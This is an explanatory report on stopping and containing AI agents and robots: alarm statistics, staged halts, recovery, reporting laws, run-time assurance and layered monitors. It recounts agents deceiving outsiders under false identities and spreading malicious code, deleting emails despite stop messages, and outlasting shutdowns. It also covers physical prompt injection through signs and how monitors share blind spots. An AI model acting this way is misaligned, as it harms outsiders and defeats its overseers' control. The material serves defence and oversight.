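About ten in every eleven alarms are false, even though the monitor correctly classifies about 99.9% of ordinary sessions. Catching every runaway session would barely change that proportion. Reducing the share of ordinary sessions that trigger an alarm from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 9% to about 49%.

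The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common runaway behaviour is. In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. With the same monitor, about 99% of alarms in those tests would have been real. An operator testing a powerful model with its filters off should therefore stop the run first and investigate afterwards, while the same alarm during routine office work may only justify a closer look.

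Staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss them, but an alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. Suppose that pausing a session costs £5 in delayed work and letting a runaway session continue costs £2,400. If the alarm has a 9% chance of being real, pausing avoids more than £200 of expected loss. Pausing would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 400 were real. A single such alarm would not justify shutting down every agent in the company if that cost £10,000 in lost business.

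### Staged responses

Staged responses begin with a cheap step that happens automatically and become more disruptive as the evidence grows. The company with a million sessions might use three stages:

1. After any alarm, the harness blocks payments, deletions and outgoing messages in that session. The agent can still read and draft while a second monitor examines the record.
2. If the second monitor agrees, the harness pauses the session, saves its state and pages a person.
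3. If the person cannot clear the alarm within a fixed time, or if many sessions raise alarms together, staff stop all the agents involved and revoke their credentials.

Suppose the second monitor confirms 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. It passes on about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones, so people review about 100 alarms instead of 1,095, and 90% of them are real. However, the second monitor wrongly clears about five runaway sessions, in addition to the five that the first one missed. The company can reduce the harm from the wrongly cleared sessions by keeping tighter limits on every session that has raised an alarm. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same model.

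Under a new rule, OpenAI similarly pauses activity if staff cannot clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. The staff who are paged can also end the experiment outright. That period starts only after the monitors notify them, and OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing.

The main benefit of this rule is that no one has to make a case for stopping an evaluation anymore. It should now stop by default unless someone can explain the alert. A pause is also easier to order than a permanent shutdown, because staff can resume the work if they were wrong.

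Fast software can still do a lot in 30 minutes. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents averaged more than five recorded actions a minute, or about 160 in half an hour. If the notification also took the full 30 minutes, they would have taken about 320 actions. At Knight's average rate of loss, half an hour would have cost more than $300 million. The rule therefore suits alerts that require judgement, while payments, deletions and other quick, damaging actions need a circuit breaker.

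The rule also depends on people answering the page and following the rule. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds within a short period. The company is also defining which behaviour requires escalation and who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

### The AI Security Institute's July incident

AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of an alert, but some had already been acting against outsiders for days. The institute had been comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with an existing one. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

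AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, partly to match the conditions a human attacker would have. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations but had judged the risk acceptable in this one. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The unsanctioned actions came almost entirely from one model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
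|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

According to AISI, most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

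The most serious run lasted at least 34.5 hours, according to the timeline in AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent had apparently mistaken the open-source project it attacked for part of the exercise. It emailed the project's two maintainers under false names. A suspicious outsider tested the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this and used a second false identity to vouch for the code.

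The outsider's warning did not alert AISI. The accounts had invented names, so they were unlikely to be traced to a British government institute. AISI's first alert came on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agents were allowed to use ordinary internet connections, so the alert might have come much later if this agent had used only those.

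Within minutes of the alert, AISI's evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity and found the malicious code it had proposed. Staff declared a security incident, stopped all the related evaluations, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Over the following hours and days, they searched the rest of the runs using automated scans and expert review. The decision to stop was probably easier than the one OpenAI's staff faced over the scanning alert in June, because malicious code in a stranger's project was clearly outside the exercise.

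AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. It is now building monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation, and it requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

### Stopping without the model's cooperation

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence group, let an OpenClaw agent work on her email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages without asking. Yue sent it instructions to stop, but "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). She had to run to the computer where it was operating. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds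 of emails.

The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue thinks the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which a harness replaces older text with a summary to save space. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer receives it. That would explain why the agent stopped asking for confirmation, but not why it ignored Yue's later messages.

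Yue's wording may have been part of the problem. PC Gamer (2026) describes a reply to Yue claiming that OpenClaw aborts its work when a user sends the single word "stop", and that a user with several queued tasks has to send it several times. Yue's messages included "do not do that" and longer variations, but not "stop" by itself. PC Gamer also raises the possibility that the story is untrue, since the public evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots. Even so, the design described in the reply would be a poor emergency stop, because a person in a hurry would have to remember the exact command.

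A message to the model is the weakest kind of stop. The model may not read it until the next cycle, and it then has to give the message more weight than the task and everything else in its text. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 showed that even a fresh reminder of the rules does not always work. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, the attacker's text may also tell it to ignore later messages. Other ways to stop an agent don't depend on its agreement:

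| Way to stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Message to the agent | The model reads it and complies |
| Stop command in the harness | The harness is working, and the user knows the command |
| Ending the process or virtual machine | Someone can reach the controls, and nothing restarts it automatically |
| Blocking network traffic | The agent has no other connection |
| Revoking credentials | Every service checks the credential at each request |

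Yue had to reach the computer because she had no working stop on her phone. Revoking the agent's access through her email provider might have been faster, since the provider could then have refused its requests wherever the agent was running. To do this quickly in an emergency, an operator needs a list, prepared in advance, of the agent's credentials and where to revoke each one.

Staff should test the stop while the agent is handling a realistic workload, because a small trial may miss the problem, as Yue's trial on a test inbox did. The agent should not have permission to change the stop or the list of people who can use it. Physical machines need a different kind of stop, because cutting the power to a moving vehicle can cause an accident.

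### What survives a halt

Ending an agent's process doesn't cancel what the agent has already set up, such as credentials. On 9 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests obtained one-year access tokens for the package service. Stopping every agent later that month would have left those tokens usable until July 2027 unless staff revoked them or removed the service.

Another agent may then use what the first one left behind. During AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's model had left where anyone could find it. The same run made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet and registered accounts with outside providers. The server disappeared when the evaluation ended, but such accounts normally stay open until someone closes them.

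Scheduled jobs are easy to miss because the agent does not have to be running when they start. Suppose the refund agent has created a job that retries failed refunds at 2 a.m., using a stored key. Staff stop the agent at 5 p.m. Nine hours later, the computer starts the job, which sends 50 refunds worth £2,000. The agent's log does not record them because the agent is off.

Other copies of the agent may also exist. Many services automatically restart a program that stops unexpectedly, and an agent may have launched helpers on other machines. OpenAI found a version of its research model still running six days after staff reported a complete shutdown. The company is now developing tools that can find and halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. A smaller operator can keep a list of every place its agents run and every account they can use.

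Revoking credentials also helps staff find anything still using them. After the services have cancelled a key, they log a refusal each time something tries to use it, which shows that a copy of the agent, a scheduled job or a thief still has the key. Staff should watch for these refusals for longer than the interval between scheduled jobs. If the refund agent could create weekly jobs, they should watch for more than a week.

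### The order of recovery

A sensible order is to halt the system, revoke its access, preserve the evidence, notify the people affected and then rebuild, though the steps can overlap.

1. **Halt.** Staff stop the agent before looking for the cause. Knight's staff did the reverse, and one of their repairs spread the fault from one server to all eight.
2. **Revoke.** They cancel the agent's credentials, and any it may have found or created, so that surviving copies and jobs cannot continue.
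3. **Preserve evidence.** They copy logs, memory, settings and storage before anyone cleans the machines. Cloud systems often delete a temporary machine's data when it shuts down, so the halt should save a copy automatically.
4. **Notify.** They tell affected outsiders what happened and what those people need to do, such as replacing a password.
5. **Rebuild.** They reinstall from a trusted copy, restore any lost data from a backup the agent could not reach, and restart with low limits.

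OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package service on 5 July, before bringing a rebuilt version online. This probably helped its investigators, who later dated the first file that agents wrote there to 20 April. They might have lost such details if staff had wiped the service.

Testers can notify a developer of an incident before they finish investigating it, so that the developer can check early whether its model is doing the same thing elsewhere. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, but OpenAI says AISI didn't tell it until 3 August. Irregular, an outside testing firm, told OpenAI on 29 July about a separate case in which an OpenAI model had broken into a real website from a misconfigured test. OpenAI has said it will review how it agrees stop conditions and incident notification with outside testers. AISI also notified GitHub before publishing its report, and worked with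 it to remove what the agents had left and contact the users involved.

The rebuild should fix the general weakness as well as the particular fault. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight accidentally used test data for live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems or for other reasons. If the refund agent pays customers twice because the payment service is slow, a longer waiting time would fix that fault. A rule in the payment service against refunding the same order twice would also prevent duplicates from causes nobody has thought of yet.

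Before restarting the refund agent, staff should compare its records with the payment service's. If the halt came after the service paid a refund but before the agent recorded it, the agent would pay that refund again.

### Reporting deadlines

Several laws require companies to report serious AI incidents, but they apply mainly to the developers of advanced models. A shop that uses someone else's model would rarely have a duty under them. The position in December 2026 is:

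| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that a critical safety incident occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
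| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, ten days for a death, two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed for most systems to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The reporting deadlines in the two US laws run from different moments. California's runs from discovery of the incident, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If a developer had discovered a qualifying incident on 28 July, New York's deadline would have fallen on 31 July and California's on 12 August. Both laws let developers amend a report later, so they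 need not wait for a complete explanation before filing. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the categories require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. AISI's incident would probably not have qualified, since it caused no known injury and the agents deceived strangers rather than their developer.

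In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the deadlines for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that a later regulation, 2026/1744, postponed compliance for most of these systems, so companies should check the amended text before relying on the original deadlines. Mills also says that a business takes on a provider's duties if it rebrands another company's system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use.

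A voluntary EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models makes "without undue delay" more precise by setting a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, the category closest to the incidents of summer 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

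Other operators will learn little from the reports that companies file in California and New York. Both states exempt these reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Anyone who wants to know how long a particular agent ran, or which alert staff missed, will still depend mostly on organisations that choose to publish their mistakes.

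## Bounding vehicles, drones and robots

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). They reported no injuries, and the doors still opened, but GDN Online says some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and online videos of rear-end collisions.

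Halting a software agent usually ends the immediate danger, but in this case the halt created it. Physical harm can also be instant and permanent, so a single action can cause the whole loss in the harm formula. Operators of such machines therefore have to define a safe stop in advance and make sure the machine can reach it without help.

### What counts as a safe state

A machine is in a safe state when it poses no serious danger and can stay that way without further decisions from the system that failed.

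| Machine | If someone cuts the power | Safe state | What it needs to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | It may sag or drop its load | Still, with brakes on and the load supported | Brakes that engage by themselves, and sometimes continued power to the gripper |
| Car in traffic | It coasts, with less control over steering and braking | Parked out of the traffic lane | Working steering, brakes and sensors for several more seconds |
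| Drone in flight | It falls | On the ground, away from people | Power, a position estimate and a clear place to land |

A drone that loses power 50 m up hits the ground in a little over three seconds, so nobody will have time to intervene.

Factory engineers have long allowed for these differences. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting power at once, braking under power and then cutting it, and braking while keeping the power on. An arm that relies on electricity to hold a heavy part may need the third kind.

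A car's safe state also depends on where it is and which of its systems still work. If the steering has failed, stopping in the lane may be the best option left, but a car that can still steer should leave the lane first. One stationary taxi is a nuisance, but a hundred could block ambulances. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that traffic authorities and company staff had to go out to the affected cars. A fleet operator should look for any single fault or command that could stop every vehicle where it stands.

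### How attackers can act on a moving machine

An attacker can feed a machine false sensor or position signals, and the machine may then respond correctly to a situation that doesn't exist. Tan, Sundar and colleagues explain in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) that the false reading can enter through the physical signal or through compromised software that carries the reading to the autopilot.

Attackers can also target the control link, which is the radio or network connection to the operator. An attacker who seizes it can send commands as the operator. Authenticating each command makes that much harder, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from blocking or delaying the link, and a stop command that arrives late can be as bad as one that never arrives.

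A single tampered update can reach a whole fleet, so the signing and pinning described for software tools apply here too. A vehicle should also install updates only when parked and keep the previous version in case the new one fails.

Robots that take orders in ordinary language are also vulnerable to prompt injection through their cameras. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. An attacker can alter the task instruction before the robot receives it, or place text on a wall or appliance for the robot to read as it works. The second kind leaves the operator's instruction unchanged, so checking the instruction would not reveal the attack.

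An attacker may want the machine to stop. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) cites research in which false but plausible warnings could keep a robot stopped or distracted. A rule to stop whenever in doubt therefore gives outsiders a way to disable the machine. Such a stoppage is tolerable for a warehouse robot but could be serious for an ambulance.

### Two experiments with printed signs

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on a real robotic vehicle that used a model that interprets images and text. They put a second vehicle directly ahead of it, so the correct command was to stop. They photographed the scene from the robot's position in varied lighting, with and without a sign meant to make the model order the vehicle forward.

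| Model | Ordered forward, no sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's written explanation included the risk of a collision but recommended going forward because of the sign. In a separate simulation, a drone chose between a clear rooftop and one covered in debris. It landed on the clear one every time until the researchers put a sign on the other, and then it chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

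*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. Each vision-language model received a photograph of the table and an order, and returned a plan. A note on the table carried either one of 20 attacks or a harmless greeting. Across 5,670 trials, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never changed the result.

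Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes that claimed some authority worked in most trials against GPT-4o and Gemini. Surprisingly, spelling out the full sorting rule in the instruction raised Gemini's failure rate to 41.2%, from 21.3% with the simplest instruction, apparently because attackers could then use the notes to rewrite the rule.

The researchers also tried three defences, with these success rates for the attacker:

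| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A second check of the plan by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text in the image first | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text worked perfectly, but a robot that sorts medicines has to read labels.

These rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much newer. The second experiment repeated 567 distinct situations ten times each, at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same every time, so the repeats added little information. Burbano and colleagues tuned their signs to the target models, which may be why the signs succeeded more often than the plain notes. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70%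 to 98% in simulation. Together the experiments show that the weakness exists across several models and tasks, but they do not establish how often a real attack would succeed.

Burbano and colleagues point out that a driverless car can't ignore all text, because a road worker may be holding up a sign it must obey. They want the machine to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its physical situation. Some of that judgement doesn't require language. With a vehicle directly ahead, driving forward was wrong regardless of the sign, and a simple program that measured the gap could have blocked the move.

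### How far a vehicle travels before it stops

Such a program needs to know how much room the vehicle requires:

**Stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)**

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) takes half a second to respond and then slows by 5 m/s every second. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m before the brakes act and 15² ÷ 10 = 22.5 m while braking, a total of 30 m.

Now suppose a remote operator has to send the brake command, and a disrupted link adds two seconds. The vehicle travels 37.5 m before the brakes act, and its total stopping distance doubles to 60 m. If a person is standing 30 m ahead, the vehicle hits them at full speed. To stop within 30 m despite the delay, it could travel at no more than about 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

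The vehicle should decide when to brake, using its own sensors and computer. A remote operator can still help with unusual situations, but the vehicle should not need a reply to stay safe. If it loses the connection, it can slow down first and pull over if the connection does not return, so that a brief gap in coverage does not strand it.

Remote help can fail for many vehicles at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. The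 cars limited the danger by waiting instead of guessing, but the remote team was sized for a normal day and could not handle the surge.

### Run-time assurance

Nobody can prove that a large model will always drive or fly safely. Run-time assurance avoids the need for that proof by putting a simpler system between the model and the machine. It works in a loop:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
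2. A monitor predicts the machine's position and speed after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller could still bring the machine to a safe state from there.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup controller takes over immediately.

The backup controller can be much less capable than the main one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that designers give up performance so that they can analyse and verify the backup. For example, a car's backup may only have to brake and stay in its lane, not navigate to a destination.

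The timing of the takeover is easy to get wrong because the vehicle keeps moving between checks. Suppose the vehicle in the stopping example is approaching a stationary obstacle and its monitor runs ten times a second. Braking takes 30 m, but the vehicle travels another 1.5 m before the next check, so the backup has to take over before the gap falls below 31.5 m. If the gap is 32 m, the monitor can let the main controller hold its speed for another tenth of a second. Accelerating at 2 m/s² instead would raise the distance needed to about 32.2 m, so the monitor must refuse that command.

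The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways the system can then respond. In the Simplex design, the backup takes control and brakes. The other design changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires, in this case by holding the speed instead of accelerating. The second design gives a smoother ride, but its software has to calculate a safe correction as well as detect the danger.

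For run-time assurance, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) requires a backup and a defined condition for switching to it, not just an alarm. It asks developers to report the longest delay and the sensors the system depends on. It also asks them to count false alarms, because a machine that keeps stopping for no reason is not much use.

Cautious assumptions can make a vehicle less useful. If engineers assume a slippery road on which the vehicle can slow by only 2.5 m/s every second, the calculated stopping distance rises from 30 m to 52.5 m, and the monitor intervenes far too early on a dry road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a method that certifies several safe regions in advance, so that the system can use one that fits the conditions. This makes the vehicle more useful, but its safety then depends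 on recognising the conditions correctly.

Simple monitors also perceive less than the models they supervise. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a major bottleneck. It lets the monitor use some of the model's outputs, which designers normally prohibit, and derives conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. Operators who adopt this design should check those conditions carefully, because the separation between monitor and model is the main reason to trust the monitor.

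### When the monitor and controller share a sensor

If an attacker makes the vehicle's distance sensor report 30 m more than the real gap, the monitor still intervenes when the reading falls to 31.5 m, but the obstacle is then only 1.5 m away. The vehicle hits it a tenth of a second later, before the brakes respond. The monitor's calculation is correct, and verifying its code would not expose the problem.

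A second sensor of a different kind helps, such as radar alongside a camera, because an attack on one may not affect the other. But the system needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Tan, Sundar and colleagues propose trusting no sensor in advance. Their drone model has two copies of each position and velocity reading, eight in all. Assuming at most one is false, their filter leaves out each reading in turn and keeps every position and speed that fits the other seven. It then picks the command closest to the original that is safe for every position and speed it kept. If no such command exists, it orders the drone to hold still.

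In their hardware experiments, a drone under sensor attack behaved safely only with the filter. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to machines with more complicated motion and tests it on a simulated vehicle.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker can corrupt no more than a limited number of sensors and a safe command is available. If both copies of a position reading come through the same receiver, one false signal corrupts both. A drone also can't always fall back on holding still, because it needs an accurate velocity estimate to hover.

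The method favours caution, so if one sensor reports a gap of 60 m and another reports 30 m, the vehicle has to act as though the gap is 30 m. An attacker who can make a sensor report an imaginary obstacle could therefore stop the vehicle at will. On a fast road, stopping might cause the kind of collision the filter is meant to prevent.

### Limits on speed, force and area

Some limits hold even when the sensors are wrong. A motor that cannot exceed a set speed or force limits the harm any command can cause. Halving a machine's speed cuts both its braking distance and the energy of an impact to a quarter. A fence around a factory arm, with a gate that stops the arm when it opens, protects people without having to detect them.

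Some limits on where a machine can go are stronger than others. A drone's software boundary fails if an attacker falsifies the drone's position, but a tether still holds it. A tether is impractical for a delivery drone, so the operator might instead choose routes where a drone that strays or falls is unlikely to hit anyone.

Regulators can also impose area limits. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into active construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 in one incident. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in that incident. Earlier corrections had not solved the problem. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that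 this was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. The company loses useful trips under a ban, but the ban works before anyone has found the cause.

The last local control is an emergency stop that works without the network or the model. On a factory arm, this is usually a button wired to a safety circuit. In a car, it should start a controlled stop to avoid the dangers seen in Wuhan. Staff should test the emergency stop with the network disconnected and the main computer unresponsive.

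### Standards and Anthropic's hardware preview

Separate standards cover accidental failure and deliberate attack. The main ones include:

| Machine | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | ISO 10218 | IEC 62443, for industrial control systems |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 for faults in electronics, and ISO 21448 for hazards without a fault, such as a misread scene | ISO/SAE 21434, and UN Regulations 155 and 156 on cybersecurity and software updates |
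| Aircraft, including drones | ASTM F3269, on run-time assurance | RTCA DO-326A |

An operator needs both safety and security analyses. A safety analysis may show that two sensors have a one-in-a-million chance of failing together, but that estimate no longer holds if one attacker can reach both.

The EU's machinery regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers AI-based safety functions for the first time. For high-risk categories, a manufacturer's own declaration that its product complies will no longer be enough, according to TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude to work with factory*.

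This could affect the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way to connect AI agents to laboratory and factory equipment. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026 and that it works with any company's language model. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "set temperature" into instructions for a particular device. The driver also produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply, such as a robot arm's maximum speed and angles. TNW suggests that whoever writes such a file in Europe may be writing a regulated safety component.

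A standard file is a better place for this information than a paper manual or one technician's memory. But users can supply the details in ordinary language, sometimes in an interview with an agent, so a wrong weight for an arm could lead to a wrong limit. Agents can also package commands into scripts that run without the model reasoning at each step. This suits fast equipment but gives the model less chance to notice a mistake.

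Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide it to recognise that foam in protein samples was a physical problem and not a software bug. Anthropic plans to develop safety evaluations with its partners during the preview and to publish findings when it makes the standard open source.

The announcement says the limits "will be enforced" but not what will enforce them. If the file only tells the agent to stay below a certain speed, a sign or a bad inference could lead it to go faster. If the driver refuses faster commands, the limit holds unless the agent can bypass or edit the driver. A limit in the arm's own safety controller is stronger still. Before connecting an agent, staff can test the limit by clearing the area, unloading the arm and sending a command slightly above the stated limit, first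 through the driver and then directly to the arm.

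## Testing whether the layers fail together

The usual argument for layered controls is that several mediocre controls can together match one very good one. Suppose a filter, a permission check and a monitor each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this assumption affects the result. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, that would happen 10% of the time, and nine of them would be useless. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers,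 but nobody says how much protection each one adds.

### What one shared cause does

Suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses come from one cause that defeats all three layers at once. This is a common-cause failure, and it changes the result:

**Joint miss rate = 0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 2%**

The 0.02 is the fifth of each layer's 10% miss rate that comes from the shared cause. It is not multiplied across layers because all three fail whenever that cause is present. The remaining 0.08 is independent for each layer, so all three miss together in 0.08³, or about 0.05%, of cases. The total is about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the original 0.1%.

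Almost all of the remaining risk is in the first term. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the total only from 2.05% to 2.00%. Halving the shared part would reduce the total to about 1.1%, with each layer still missing 10% overall. An operator with money for one improvement should therefore usually spend it on separating the existing layers.

The operator should also count only the layers that could stop the harm in question, since a control on one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another part. For some attacks, there may be no such layer. Chu sorted the research on agent security into 28 categories and found no published defence in seven of them, although three of those seven contain documented attacks.

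### Measured overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication on checks that approve or block an agent's actions. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang gave them 1,119 example actions, including 560 that they should have blocked. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the 560, and the two judges compared here each missed 10.5%.

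| Pair of layers | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules were less accurate than either judge but made a much better second layer. Dividing the measured rate by the predicted one gives a score of 1 if the layers fail independently. The two judges score about 4.7, and the rules with one judge score about 0.9. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar ratio for an AI that writes code and another that checks it, and recommends measuring it again whenever either model changes.

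Using a second judge from a different developer made little difference, since DeepSeek's judge overlapped with the others about as much as judges from a single developer overlapped with each other. Improving an existing layer can also be wasted effort. Yang added extra rules that cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules also missed 53% of a set of mostly cloud-related actions they were not designed for, which makes them a weak layer for such actions even if they fail independently of the judge. On commands from another research team, the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between fully overlapping and independent failures. Combining the rules with a judge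 is sensible, but Yang did not establish that they fail independently.

A similar experiment with whole programs shows why layers are still worth having. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents a specification for a missile-launch decision program and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every program had in common. Although this overlap made redundancy less valuable, having three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

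### Finding the shared causes

The usual shared causes are mundane, and an operator can look for each one by name.

| Shared cause | How it defeats several layers | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | Every service that accepts it lets the holder in | A different credential for each service and task |
| One administrator account | The holder can turn off the limits, the monitor and the logs | Different people control the agent, the monitor and the backups |
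| One supplier | A bad update or an outage affects everything it provides | At least one limit that the supplier cannot change |
| One model as worker and monitor | Both overlook the same things, and one hidden instruction may work on both | A fixed rule alongside the monitor |
| One false assumption about the environment | Every control designed around it fails | A test of the assumption from inside the agent's environment |

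OpenAI's agents used one shared package service to get past both a sandbox and a network control. Anthropic ran its tests assuming that internet access was closed, and later found that it had relied on a single layer.

A human reviewer can also share a weakness with the monitor. Ghanem points out that reviewers who see the monitor's verdict before forming their own are no longer an independent check, and recommends that they record their own judgement before seeing it.

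Lists like this miss the connections nobody remembers making, so the operator should also run a drill on a copy of the system with imitation services:

1. Choose one harm and list every layer that should prevent or limit it.
2. Attempt the harm with all the layers on. Let the attempt continue past each block, so that the later layers also get a turn, and record what every layer does.
3. Turn off one layer at a time and repeat.
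4. Turn everything back on. Then assume that an attacker holds each shared credential or account in turn, or that each shared assumption is false, and record what still holds.
5. Restore the system and confirm that every layer works again.

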